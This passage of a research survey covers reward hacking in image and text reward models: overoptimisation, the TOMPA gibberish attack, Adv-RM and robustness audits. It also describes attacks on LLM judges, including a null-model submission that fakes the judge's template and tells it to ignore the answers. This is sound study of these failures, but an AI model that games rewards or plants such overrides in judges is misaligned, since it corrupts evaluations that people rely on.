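| T2I-CompBench, 2D layout | 28.01 | 22.06 |

Wang and colleagues call the first three graders independent because none of them were used in training. Scores from all three rose, so a team that relied on them would have reported an improvement. But the generator had become worse at following the requested style, counting objects and placing them correctly, and its pictures had become oversaturated.

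Some T2I-CompBench scores fell, but those for colour, shape and texture rose by 0.8 to 3.5 points. These are the categories that the benchmark grades with BLIP-VQA. The experiment can't show whether the objects really looked better or whether BLIP also gives higher scores to vivid pictures.

Wang and colleagues blame part of the damage on the training method. GRPO, the common form of reinforcement learning they used, converts each score into an advantage:

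advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Pictures made from the same prompt often get nearly identical scores. If a group's standard deviation is 0.001, a picture that scores 0.002 above the mean gets an advantage of 2, the same as one that scores 0.2 above the mean when the standard deviation is 0.1. Training then strongly reinforces whatever caused the trivial difference, which may well be a quirk of the reward model.

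### PickScore training and a private alternative

Ban and colleagues, most of them at the company Arena, found a similar pattern when they trained a newer generator, FLUX.2-dev, on PickScore alone. They saved copies of the generator during training and had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare each copy's pictures with the original generator's on 1,000 real user prompts. PickScore rose throughout training, but even the best copy won only 46.1 per cent of the comparisons. On how well the pictures followed the prompt, the tuned generator was behind from the first check and fell further behind as training continued.

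The overall loss is less certain than the loss of faithfulness, because a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, gave the PickScore-tuned generator 51.7 per cent, or about even.

The team repeated the experiment with its own reward model, trained on about 5 million votes from Arena's public leaderboard, where people compare pictures without knowing which generators made them. This model did little better as the sole reward. The best copy won 50.7 per cent of comparisons when Gemini judged and 41.7 per cent when GPT-5.4 did, and faithfulness again declined. Keeping a reward model private therefore doesn't prevent this failure, because its owner can still overoptimise against it. Publishing the model adds a different problem, because once many developers train against it, its score no longer works as an independent test of their generators.

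### What the pictures look like

Ban and colleagues also examined 205 cases in which a generator tuned with extra rewards for following the prompt lost to the original. The tuned generator repeatedly added garbled writing that nobody had asked for, such as strings of letters on a napkin, and drifted towards cinematic photographs when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration.

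Hong and colleagues saw cruder faults in Janus-Pro, a smaller open generator. Training on HPSv2 produced garish colours and vibrant backgrounds. Under every reward they tried, the pictures showed bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. HPSv2 and aesthetic scores rose while measures of how well the pictures matched their prompts fell, and after about 1,200 steps the HPSv2-trained version's scores began to collapse.

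To test whether reward models detect such faults, the team collected 202 pairs of pictures made from the same prompts, in which people had marked one picture as free of artefacts and the other as containing them. HPSv2 gave the clean picture the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53 per cent, no better than guessing. Aesthetic Score did so in 42 per cent. ImageReward did best of the existing scorers at 68 per cent, counting ties as half. Training a generator on HPSv2 therefore does little to discourage deformed hands.

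The third route can produce unrecognisable pictures. *VARD* (2025) reports that back-propagating a reward without penalising drift from the original model turned the generator's pictures into texture-like noise. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that ReFL and DRaFT produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise, and that people gave better ratings to its own method, which uses only scores. Training on scores alone can still produce strange results. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a generator rewarded for drawing the right number of animals learned to write the number in the picture, and the judging model scored this as correct.

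### Why related scorers agree

Suppose two scorers share part of their error:

score A = true quality + shared bias + A's own error

score B = true quality + shared bias + B's own error

If training against scorer A lowers true quality by 1 and raises the bias it shares with scorer B by 3, both scores and their average rise by 2. Scorer B can help detect a generator that exploits A's own error, but not one that exploits the shared bias.

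A common backbone is one likely source of shared bias. HPSv2, PickScore and Aesthetic Score all build on CLIP's representation of a picture, so if it doesn't capture that an object is misplaced, the small amount of extra training may not fix this. But ImageReward starts from BLIP and its score still rose in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so the backbone can't be the whole explanation. The training data are also similar, since all these models learn from people's reactions to pictures. Ban and colleagues point out that votes between two pictures are weak evidence of whether every requested object is present. A voter may pick the more attractive picture. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) lists brightness, contrast and saturation among the features a generator can exploit, much like the adjustments that raised VMAF scores.

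Even so, two models built on CLIP can score the same images differently. Shen and colleagues used different reward models to select training pairs for BrushNet, a model that fills in missing parts of pictures. HPSv2 gave higher scores to bright, detailed, vivid results, while PickScore gave higher scores to dim, plain, muted ones. On one benchmark, training on HPSv2's selections raised ImageReward from 12.72 to 12.89 and HPSv3 from 5.75 to 5.98, but PickScore barely changed. GPT-4's grade rose by half a point, compared with 3.3 points after training on PickScore's selections. When the team added more data selected with HPSv2, the public models' scores kept rising but GPT-4's grade fell sharply.

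In that case, PickScore's flat result was a useful warning, even though PickScore shares a backbone with HPSv2. Related scorers are much more informative when they disagree than when they agree. *VARD* used HPSv2 to check generators trained on other rewards, on the grounds that all of them reflect human preferences. That common origin makes a high HPSv2 score less convincing as an independent check.

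### Combining rewards

Averaging several scorers helps most when their errors differ. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, adding CLIP similarity to HPSv2 brought the UniGenBench score back to 61.81, half a point above the untrained generator, though some oversaturation remained. A published recipe that combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore did much worse on FLUX.2-dev, winning only 29.0 per cent of comparisons with the original generator, against 46.1 per cent for PickScore alone. Combining three CLIP-based scorers offered no protection, although the mix may not be the only cause of the poor result because the recipe also trained on extra tasks.

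Shen and colleagues averaged the rankings from all their reward models. In GPT-4's evaluations, the combination never gave the best result on either base model, but it came close on three of the four tests. Its practical advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which reward model suits which base model. For example, HPSv2 worked well on FLUX.1 Fill, whose pictures start out plain, but poorly on BrushNet, whose pictures are already vibrant.

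Ban and colleagues got more from adding a second, different kind of reward. They had an open model answer DSG-style questions about each picture, averaging about 18 per prompt, and used the share of "yes" answers as the reward. Training on this reward and PickScore together raised the win rate to 57.7 per cent, while training on the questions alone gave only 36.6 per cent. Each reward seems to catch problems that the other misses.

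They also turned the garbled writing and the drift towards photographs into vetoes:

safe reward = reward − veto × max(reward, 0)

The veto is 1 if a detector finds the fault and 0 otherwise. When it is 1, any positive preference reward is removed and a negative one is left unchanged. A picture that passes gets no extra reward, so the generator can't gain reward just by satisfying the detector. When the team added the detector's verdict as an ordinary reward instead, the PickScore version won 41.9 per cent of comparisons, against 57.1 per cent with the veto. The veto alone didn't beat the same recipe without it, which won 58.1 per cent, but averaging the weights of the two trained versions raised the figure to 62.6 per cent.

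### Penalties, comparisons and newer scorers

Most methods limit how far the generator may drift from the original, usually with the same KL penalty used for language models. *ImageReFL* (2025) instead uses the original generator for the early steps of each picture, which preserves variety. CARINOX restrains the noise and also caps the influence of each reward on every step. Without the cap, a prompt for a black dog and a brown cat produced waxy, anatomically implausible animals. These limits slow the damage but don't remove its cause. Ban and colleagues trained with a light KL penalty, and faithfulness still fell.

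Wang and colleagues replaced scores with comparisons. For each prompt, a judge compares every picture in the group with every other, and a picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This stops a tiny difference in score from turning into a huge advantage. The UniGenBench score rose from 61.30 to 69.46 and the T2I-CompBench score from 48.17 to 51.85, without the usual artefacts. Some of the gain may come from a better judge, because the comparisons used a different model from the ordinary scoring, one that reasons before it answers.

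A newer reward model can also fix known faults. HPSv3 was trained on 1.5 million compared pairs and is built on a larger language-and-vision model instead of CLIP. *HPSv3* (2025) tuned one generator with ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 in turn and found the least reward hacking with HPSv3. The developers ran this comparison themselves, and a new model's advantage can last only until generators are exploiting its faults too. More preference data helps, but slowly. Without the vetoes or the weight averaging, Ban and colleagues' recipe won 53.7 per cent of comparisons when they trained the reward model on 10,000 pairs and 64.2 per cent when they used 5.6 million.

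### When the gain is real

Some improvements from training on public rewards are visible to human raters. Kasaei and colleagues had seven people rate pictures from 200 prompts without knowing which method made them. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well each picture matched its prompt, CARINOX raised SD-Turbo's score from 0.46 to 0.75 and a stronger generator's from 0.62 to 0.79. Two of the four rewards came from HPS and ImageReward, and the other two came from question-answering judges.

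Arena's leaderboard gives similar evidence for trained generators. In blind votes, Ban and colleagues' best version of FLUX.2-dev scored 69 Elo points higher than the original, which corresponds to winning about 60 per cent of direct comparisons with it. The published results don't specify whether this version was trained with PickScore or Arena's own reward model, so they show that the combined method works but don't prove that PickScore helped.

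How much a public reward helps may depend on how good the generator already is. Hong and colleagues trained two sizes of Janus-Pro on HPSv2 and had GPT-4o grade the results from 0 to 1. They also added ArtifactReward, an open model prompted to look for unrealistic faults. It picked the clean picture in about 80 per cent of their 202 pairs.

| Generator | Matches the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
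|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| with HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| with HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| with HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| with HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Training with HPSv2 alone improved the small generator on all three measures, but on the large one it raised aesthetics and lowered the other two. A strong generator has fewer real faults for a rough reward to correct than a weak one, so more of any further rise in its score probably comes from exploiting the reward. Results from training with PickScore fit this pattern. FLUX.2-dev, trained with PickScore alone, had a win rate of 46.1 per cent against its original version. Ideogram 4, which started with a higher Arena rating, reached only 33.4 per cent, even though its training added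 a reward for rendering text correctly.

Blind human votes on new pictures are the best evidence of a real gain. If they are too expensive, the next best is a judge that wasn't used in training and shares no backbone or preference data with the reward model. That judge also shouldn't be used to choose which version to report. Ban and colleagues used Gemini to pick the best of several saved versions. The final generator trained with Arena's reward then scored 66.0 per cent with Gemini, but 57.2 per cent with GPT-5.4, which wasn't used to pick the version. The gap may simply reflect differences between the judges, but picking the version that scores highest with a judge also tends to inflate that judge's score for it.

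People can miss a loss of variety if they see one picture at a time. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) compared generators tuned to the same aesthetic score and found that two standard methods, one using gradients and one using only scores, produced pictures with much the same style, background and sunlight. FID can detect some of this loss. It measures how far a set of pictures differs statistically from a set of real photographs, so lower is better. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024) found that optimizing hard for ImageReward made FID worse. CARINOX made pictures match their prompts much better, but it also raised FID from 8.1 to 12.9 on SD-Turbo.

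## Text reward models: gibberish that outscores good answers

Reward models for text do the same job for chatbots that ImageReward and HPSv2 do for image generators. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored highest of the downloadable models in Malik and colleagues' comparison. Its developers trained it on 26 million compared pairs, according to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026). In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write answers that this reward model would score highly. The answers are gibberish, but on average they score at least about twice as high as answers from GPT-5.

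### Scrambling the vocabulary

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number, and a table called a tokeniser converts between numbers and text. The attack, named TOMPA, repeats five steps:

1. The attacking model reads a prompt and writes an answer in ordinary language.
2. A fixed rule assigns each token a number in the reward model's vocabulary, either its own number or a different one.
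3. The reward model's tokeniser turns these numbers into text, which no longer makes sense.
4. The reward model scores this text as an answer to the prompt.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the attacking model more likely to write answers that lead to high scores after scrambling.

Zhang and colleagues tried two scrambling rules. In the first, the attacking model is Qwen3-8B, whose tokeniser differs from the reward model's Llama tokeniser, so the same token IDs stand for different text in the two models. In the second, the attacking model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares the reward model's tokeniser, so the team used one fixed random shuffle of the vocabulary.

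Without scrambling, a language model would start from fluent answers and mostly try variations on them. Scrambling makes training start its search from text that no person would write. The team also switched off the usual KL penalty.

### Scores for nonsense

The team trained the attacking models on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, then tested them on 100 prompts from a different collection, with eight answers to each.

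| Answers | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| TOMPA, different tokeniser | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| TOMPA, random shuffle | 43.78 | 100% |

The standard formula for converting reward scores into preferences turns a 26.3-point lead into odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would choose the gibberish over GPT-5's answer.

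The random-token control shows that high scores depend on particular patterns found by training the attacking model. Each control answer was a string of 2,048 tokens drawn at random, and none beat GPT-5, so the reward model does not give high scores to just any text unlike its training data. The attacking model had no initial advantage in the first variant, where its scrambled answers scored about −17 at the start of training, well below the random tokens.

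Random tokens are a weak control for repetition, because TOMPA's answers repeat the same fragments. In a test on shortened answers, one answer scored over 30 at its full 2,048 tokens but only about 7 when cut to 1,792, and versions below 1,024 tokens got low or negative scores. Repetition alone would not explain such a jump near the end. A reward model of this kind computes its score from its internal state after the last token, so the final stretch may matter more than the rest. The attacking model was also rewarded only for complete answers, so it had no reason to make the shorter versions score well.

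The answers from the different-tokeniser variant are mostly reserved tokens, which the tokeniser sets aside for special purposes, along with text fragments. A filter could remove the reserved tokens before scoring, but it would probably help less against the random shuffle, which left special tokens in place and rearranged the ordinary ones. A related reward model built on Qwen has the same problem. It gave 21.38 to a mixture of Chinese phrases, short Arabic words and programming terms, and 9.44 to GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

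Anyone who reads these answers will reject them, which limits their use to an attacker. They are more dangerous where nobody reads the text, such as when a filter uses reward scores to pick training data from millions of documents. Ordinary chatbot training is less likely to produce gibberish this extreme, because it starts from a model that writes fluently and usually penalises drift from that model. But it can still move partway towards gibberish. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists repeating rare tokens among the ways that chatbots in training exploit their reward models.

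### 768,000 queries

TOMPA uses only the reward model's score for each answer, which a black-box interface would also provide. The published weights therefore helped this attack only by allowing unlimited, unmonitored scoring.

Zhang and colleagues' training curves run for 1,500 steps. Each step scored eight answers to each of 64 prompts, or 512 answers, for a total of 768,000 scores. The average score against the Llama reward model rose only slowly during the first 500 steps, or 256,000 scores, and then much faster. An attacker limited to 200,000 queries might have given up and concluded that the model was sound.

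If the same reward model were available only through a paid interface, the price would probably not stop anyone. At the maximum length, the answers total about 1.6 billion tokens, which would cost about $1,600 at a hypothetical price of one dollar per million tokens. A limit on requests would be a greater obstacle, since the attack would take nearly nine days at one request a second and 77 days at 10,000 requests a day.

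However, a provider that sells reward scores for training can't set the limit very low. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots in the ordinary way with 128 prompts per step and four answers to each, which also makes 512 scores per step. Their settings imply about 640 steps, or roughly 330,000 scores for one run. A cap that stopped TOMPA could easily stop a run like this too. The provider would have to check what people were sending, and hundreds of thousands of gibberish answers should be easy to notice.

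Once trained, the attacking model can produce more high-scoring gibberish without further queries, because it worked on prompts it hadn't seen in training. Rationing queries is therefore most useful before anyone has completed an attack.

### What gradients add for text

TOMPA shows that an attacker can succeed without gradients, but not whether gradients would have made the attack easier. Tamber and colleagues compared attacks with and without gradients on several kinds of text-scoring model, including the same Skywork model. For reward models, they repeatedly edited answers that people had rejected until those answers outscored the preferred ones. At each step, they scored 256 candidate edits and kept the best, for up to 512 steps.

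The attacks proposed edits in different ways. One made crude changes, such as swapping letters or deleting words. Another used gradients to choose replacement tokens. A third used a separate public language model to generate words that fit the context, which requires no access to the target's weights. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps.

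| Target | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 99.7% (63) | 100% (16) | 100% (34) |
| Reranker | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) |
| The team's 3B reward model | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Skywork 8B reward model | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) |

Retrievers and rerankers are search models that score how well a passage matches a query. Gradients clearly helped against both, halving the number of steps needed against the retriever. Against the two reward models, the language-model swaps worked better than the gradients.

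Gradients help much less with text than with images because words can't change by tiny amounts the way pixels can. All the attacks in the table, including the gradient-guided one, had to score their candidates to find out which worked. An attacker with the weights could also combine gradients with a language model's suggestions, which the comparison doesn't cover.

The language-model swaps took about 30,000 scores per answer against the Skywork model. TOMPA took 768,000 scores once, about as many as the swaps would need for 25 answers, so it requires fewer scores overall for anyone who wants more answers than that. The two attacks had different targets to beat, and the edited answers are often easier to read, so an attacker might choose between them for other reasons.

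The Skywork results also show that a larger or more accurate reward model isn't necessarily safer. Crude edits succeeded against 86.0 per cent of answers on the 1-billion-parameter version, 57.3 per cent on the 3-billion version and 84.0 per cent on the 8-billion version.

### Poor answers that people can read

An attacker who wants to get past a human reader needs text that looks like an answer. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found such answers by looking for disagreement between two reward models. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model with this reward:

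attack reward = R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above a threshold

attack reward = R₁ − C, otherwise

R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the other reward model's score, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The constant C ensures that answers below the threshold always earn less than those above it. The team set λ between 8 and 12, so the attacking model gains most from answers with a very low R₂. If λ is 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the other model earns 21, while one that scores 2 on both earns −18.

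Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models. Four people compared pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced them. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that people considered worse. The last column shows the results of simply training a language model against the reward model for three times as long as worked best.

| Target | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B | Long training, judged by people |
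|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 82% | 18% |

Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B Nemotron model to answers without punctuation. When Llama 405B, a general-purpose language model, acted as judge, its verdicts matched human judgments for two of the reward models but missed most of the third's failures. The scoring rule may explain part of that gap, because it counted the judge's verdict only if it stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also have worked on the judge.

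Adv-RM's attacks transferred weakly, if at all, to other reward models. This is expected because the method rewards disagreement between two models, so it searches for errors that one makes and the other doesn't. It will miss bad answers that both models overrate.

Like TOMPA, Adv-RM uses scores and no gradients, but it needs scores from two reward models. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward was the second model for two of the three targets. A published reward model can therefore help an attacker target a different one, even if the target's weights are private and the attacker can only query it.

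### Retraining on the attacks

The developer of a reward model can use the same answers to repair it. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an Adv-RM answer, and retrained the reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new version and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

The main benefit of the repaired reward model was that training stayed stable for longer, with chatbots trained against it improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, rose slightly, from 83.3 to 84.0. The best chatbot was only a little better than before when judged by a large reward model instead of humans.

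The full repair process took 672 hours of graphics-card time, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 attack examples made the resulting chatbots worse, possibly because the examples were too similar to one another.

Disagreement between two reward models is a good warning sign of a poor answer when it is extreme, but close to useless when it is mild. Bukharin and colleagues found that the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 for Adv-RM's answers but only −0.05 for ordinary ones. Skipping the attack and penalising every answer on which the models disagree would therefore work poorly for ordinary answers.

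Tamber and colleagues tried a broader repair, training a 3-billion-parameter reward model on crude edits, gradient-guided swaps, small shifts in the numbers that represent each token, and irrelevant sentences inserted into answers. The success rate of crude edits fell from 93.3 to 62.7 per cent, and that of gradient-guided swaps from 95.3 to 64.7. Language-model swaps still succeeded 97.0 per cent of the time, though they needed 83 steps on average instead of 49. The team also hardened an 8-billion-parameter reward model and used it to train a chatbot. Against a chatbot trained with the unhardened model, it won 46 per cent of comparisons and lost 40 per cent, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge.

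To measure how much a query limit would help, the same team attacked a retriever with crude edits. The smaller search could use at most 8,192 scores per passage and the larger one at most 131,072.

| Retriever | Success with the smaller search | Success with the larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Hardened against crude edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

Hardening nearly stopped the attack when the attacker could make only a few queries, but most attacks still succeeded with many. If reward models behave the same way, publishing the weights would cancel much of the benefit of hardening, because anyone with a local copy can run that many queries. Neither team tested its repaired models on gibberish like TOMPA's, so it isn't clear whether the repairs would help against it.

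### Ordinary rewording

Reward models can also go wrong when nobody is attacking them. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 popular reward models on ten everyday changes to prompts and answers. Five affect the prompt: typing errors, extra spaces around punctuation, added emphasis, an irrelevant username at the end, and an irrelevant web link at the end. Five affect the answer: synonyms, extra length, formatting with headings and lists, translation into another language, and translation combined with extra length and formatting.

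For each pair of answers, the test takes the probability that the reward model assigns to the answer people preferred, and measures how far it falls after the change:

effect size = average fall / standard deviation of the falls

A positive effect means the reward model's confidence in the right answer fell. To check whether a fall could be due to chance, the test repeatedly flips the signs of the individual falls at random and counts how often the result is equally strong.

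Zang and colleagues report that 21 of the 26 models failed on both kinds of change. In their detailed results for chat prompts, however, only 15 models had significant falls of both kinds, and 22 had at least one. Synonyms and translation did the most damage, although both are meant to preserve an answer's meaning. The models held up much better on mathematics and code.

The Skywork model that TOMPA attacked was among those affected. Synonyms, translation and typing errors made it less confident in the preferred answer, with effect sizes of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.27 respectively. Longer and more heavily formatted answers made it more confident. These figures measure confidence, so they don't show how often the model switched to the wrong answer.

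The weaknesses seem to carry over to chatbots trained with these reward models. Zang and colleagues picked five reward models that had done well in the test and five that had done badly. They trained chatbots with each, once on clean data and once on data altered in the same ways as in the test. The worse a reward model had done, the more the altered data harmed its chatbot, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Picking models from the two extremes tends to inflate the correlation compared with using all 26.

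Withholding the weights would not prevent these failures, since typing errors and synonyms occur in ordinary use. It would make it harder for outsiders to find these failures and the hidden biases that an audit of an open reward model can reveal.

### The overoptimisation curves

Long before TOMPA, Gao and colleagues had measured what happens when a language model trains against an imperfect reward model. Their best-of-n curve for the gold score has a counterpart for reinforcement learning:

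gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is again the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at about 37 per cent of the distance at which the gain falls back to zero, compared with 50 per cent for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also moves the model much further from the original for the same improvement, so the same divergence can mean very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

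Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed that it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that, more data and larger reward models both helped. A larger chatbot gained less from training but, to the team's surprise, didn't exploit the reward model any faster.

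Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues later explained why more data helps so slowly. In their simplified model, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the reward model learns nothing about any others. Training can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M lies at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by less than 40 per cent.

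They tested the prediction over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and training much smaller ones on its preferences. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 per cent, so this test alone doesn't establish the exact form. For the two larger reward models, √log M was more clearly the better fit.

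These experiments all used answers that an ordinary chatbot might write. TOMPA's gibberish is far outside that range, and the 26 million comparisons behind the Skywork model probably included very little like it. That could explain why a model that is so accurate on normal answers scores gibberish so badly. The curves describe how quickly a reward model becomes unreliable as a chatbot drifts from its starting point, but they set no limit on how wrong its scores can be when someone searches for text unlike a chatbot's usual answers.

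Overoptimisation can occur even when there is no reward model for anyone to download. Methods such as DPO can train a chatbot without a separate reward model, and quality can still fall when training goes too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

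## Judges with private weights: how far attacks carry over

Many public benchmarks for chatbots use a closed model as the judge. Outsiders can still attack the judge by querying it through a paid interface, or by developing an attack on a public model and transferring it to the judge.

### One answer to every question

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) took the first route in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, using a "null model", a program that ignores the question and always returns the same text. They ran it on three popular benchmarks that all used GPT-4-1106-Preview, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, as the judge. The judge compares each answer with a reference model's answer in AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, and scores it out of 10 in MT-Bench.

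The team had no access to GPT-4's weights and assumed the test questions were secret. But it could query GPT-4 through the paid interface, and it knew each benchmark's template, the standard text that surrounds the question and answers in the judge's input.

The AlpacaEval version of the constant text imitates the template. It appears to end the answer, tells the judge to ignore the answers above, and supplies a new question, "Output nothing", with two empty answers. A judge that fails to detect where the submission ends will compare the two empty answers, and GPT-4 tends to prefer whichever comes first. The text also has to work when the benchmark swaps the order of the answers. The reference model's real answer then comes after the fake question and seems to violate its instruction.

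The team then improved the text by random search. They added a short string of tokens, changed one token at a time, and kept each change that made GPT-4 at least as likely to pick the null model. They tuned the string on a few public questions from another collection. For AlpacaEval, the search ran 384 rounds with 10 questions each, which makes 3,840 gradings, or twice that if it tried both answer orders. By the same calculation, the other two benchmarks needed 768 and 256 gradings.

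| Benchmark | Best verified model, October 2024 | Handwritten text | After random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench (mark out of 10) | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

AlpacaEval adjusts for length to stop models from winning just by writing more. The adjustment raised the win rate of the null model, whose text is short, from 76.9 to 86.5 per cent.

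Texts containing a request to be picked or a claim to meet all the criteria won less than 1 per cent of comparisons when GPT-4 was the judge. Optimised tokens without the fake template also failed, so the template was essential.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval test with two open judges, Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The handwritten text won only 2.9 and 0.4 per cent of comparisons, perhaps because these models are worse than GPT-4 at following instructions, including fake ones. But after a search of 8,192 rounds with 8 questions each, the text won about 95 per cent against both. That search took 65,536 gradings, 17 times as many as the one against GPT-4. It used no gradients, so having the weights helped mainly by making the extra gradings free.

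It is unclear whether the maintainers of the three benchmarks have since closed this gap. Neither of the two defences tested in the paper was enough. The first was to keep the official template private and publish only paraphrases. With the smaller Llama model as judge, the team ran its search on four paraphrased templates, and the result still won 92.1 per cent of comparisons under the official template. The second was to filter out improbable text. When the team set the filter loosely enough to pass all of GPT-4's ordinary answers, the handwritten text passed too.

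A benchmark's operators could easily catch a null model because its 805 answers are identical. But the team showed, using answers from GPT-3.5, that the same text also works when appended to real answers. Searching submissions for pieces of the benchmark's template would probably catch this version too, at least until someone disguised the text.

### Phrases learned on a small model

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for universal phrases, short phrases that would raise the score of any text when added to the end. They learned the phrases on FlanT5-xl, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and then tested them on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5.

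The search starts with an empty phrase. It tries every word in an English word list, keeps the one that raises the average score most, and then looks for the next word. The team used 40 machine-written summaries for one set of phrases and 24 chatbot replies for another. When the judge gave marks from 1 to 5, the search used the expected mark:

expected mark = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 5 × P(5)

Here P(k) is the probability that the judge writes the mark k. The expected mark changes slightly with every added word, so the search can detect progress before the written mark changes. This requires the judge's probabilities, which FlanT5 provided but GPT-3.5's interface didn't. The team also tried using gradients to choose the words, but this worked less well than trying them all.

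The judge either scored each text on its own, which the paper calls absolute scoring, or chose the better of two texts. The table shows how four-word phrases affected FlanT5 itself, with separate phrases for the two formats.

| Quality judged | Mark, before | Mark, after | Chance of winning a comparison, before | Chance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 | 4.74 | 50% | 51.3% |
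| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 | 4.35 | 50% | 57.1% |
| Replies, overall | 2.93 | 4.63 | 50% | 53.9% |
| Replies, continuity | 3.02 | 4.32 | 50% | 54.1% |

Adding four words to almost any text was enough to rank it first under absolute scoring, but barely affected the results of pairwise comparison. Raina and colleagues suggest that when a text is scored on its own, a phrase can push it into a region where the judge gives high marks for no good reason, while in a comparison the phrase has to work against whatever text it is compared with.

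The phrases carried over unevenly to other judges. Those meant to raise continuity scores for replies worked well on all three, but those meant to raise overall quality scores worked less well on the stronger models, and results on summaries were mixed. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to shorter phrases, possibly because the longer ones fit FlanT5 too closely. According to the paper's abstract, the phrases can make unseen judges give the maximum score whatever the text, but this is true only of the paper's best cases.

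The team tried only the absolute-scoring phrases on other judges and didn't test GPT-3.5 on comparisons because of the cost, so the evidence that comparisons are robust to universal phrases comes from one small open model. The null model also won on two pairwise benchmarks by replacing the comparison with a fake one. Comparisons are more expensive too, since ranking 16 summaries takes 240 comparisons, counting both orders, but only 16 absolute scores.

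Raina and colleagues also tried to detect the phrases by how improbable they made the text, and call the method fairly effective. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that were attacks with the share of attacks caught. On the summaries, F1 was 0.70 to 0.74, but half of the test texts were attacks, so flagging every text would have scored 0.67. F1 was higher on replies, at up to 0.82.

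### CLIP as a surrogate for video metrics

Adversarial images can carry over from public models too, and the usual surrogate is CLIP. In *Cross-Modal Transferable Image-to-Video Attack on Video Quality Metrics*, Gotin, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2025) used it against three metrics that, unlike VMAF, rate a video without using the original. They treated these metrics as private and built the attack on CLIP and public models that rate still images. The attack changes each frame's pixels so that the surrogates' internal features point away from those of the original frame, and it adds a term to keep the noise steady from one frame to the next.

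The team applied the attack to short clips at strengths from 1/255 to 50/255. A stronger attack does more visible damage, so a sound metric's score should fall steadily as the strength rises. They measured how closely the scores followed a falling straight line, and counted a low correlation as a success for the attacker. On VSFA, one of the metrics, an attack built on an image metric alone left the correlation at 0.849. Adding CLIP to the attack reduced it to 0.472.

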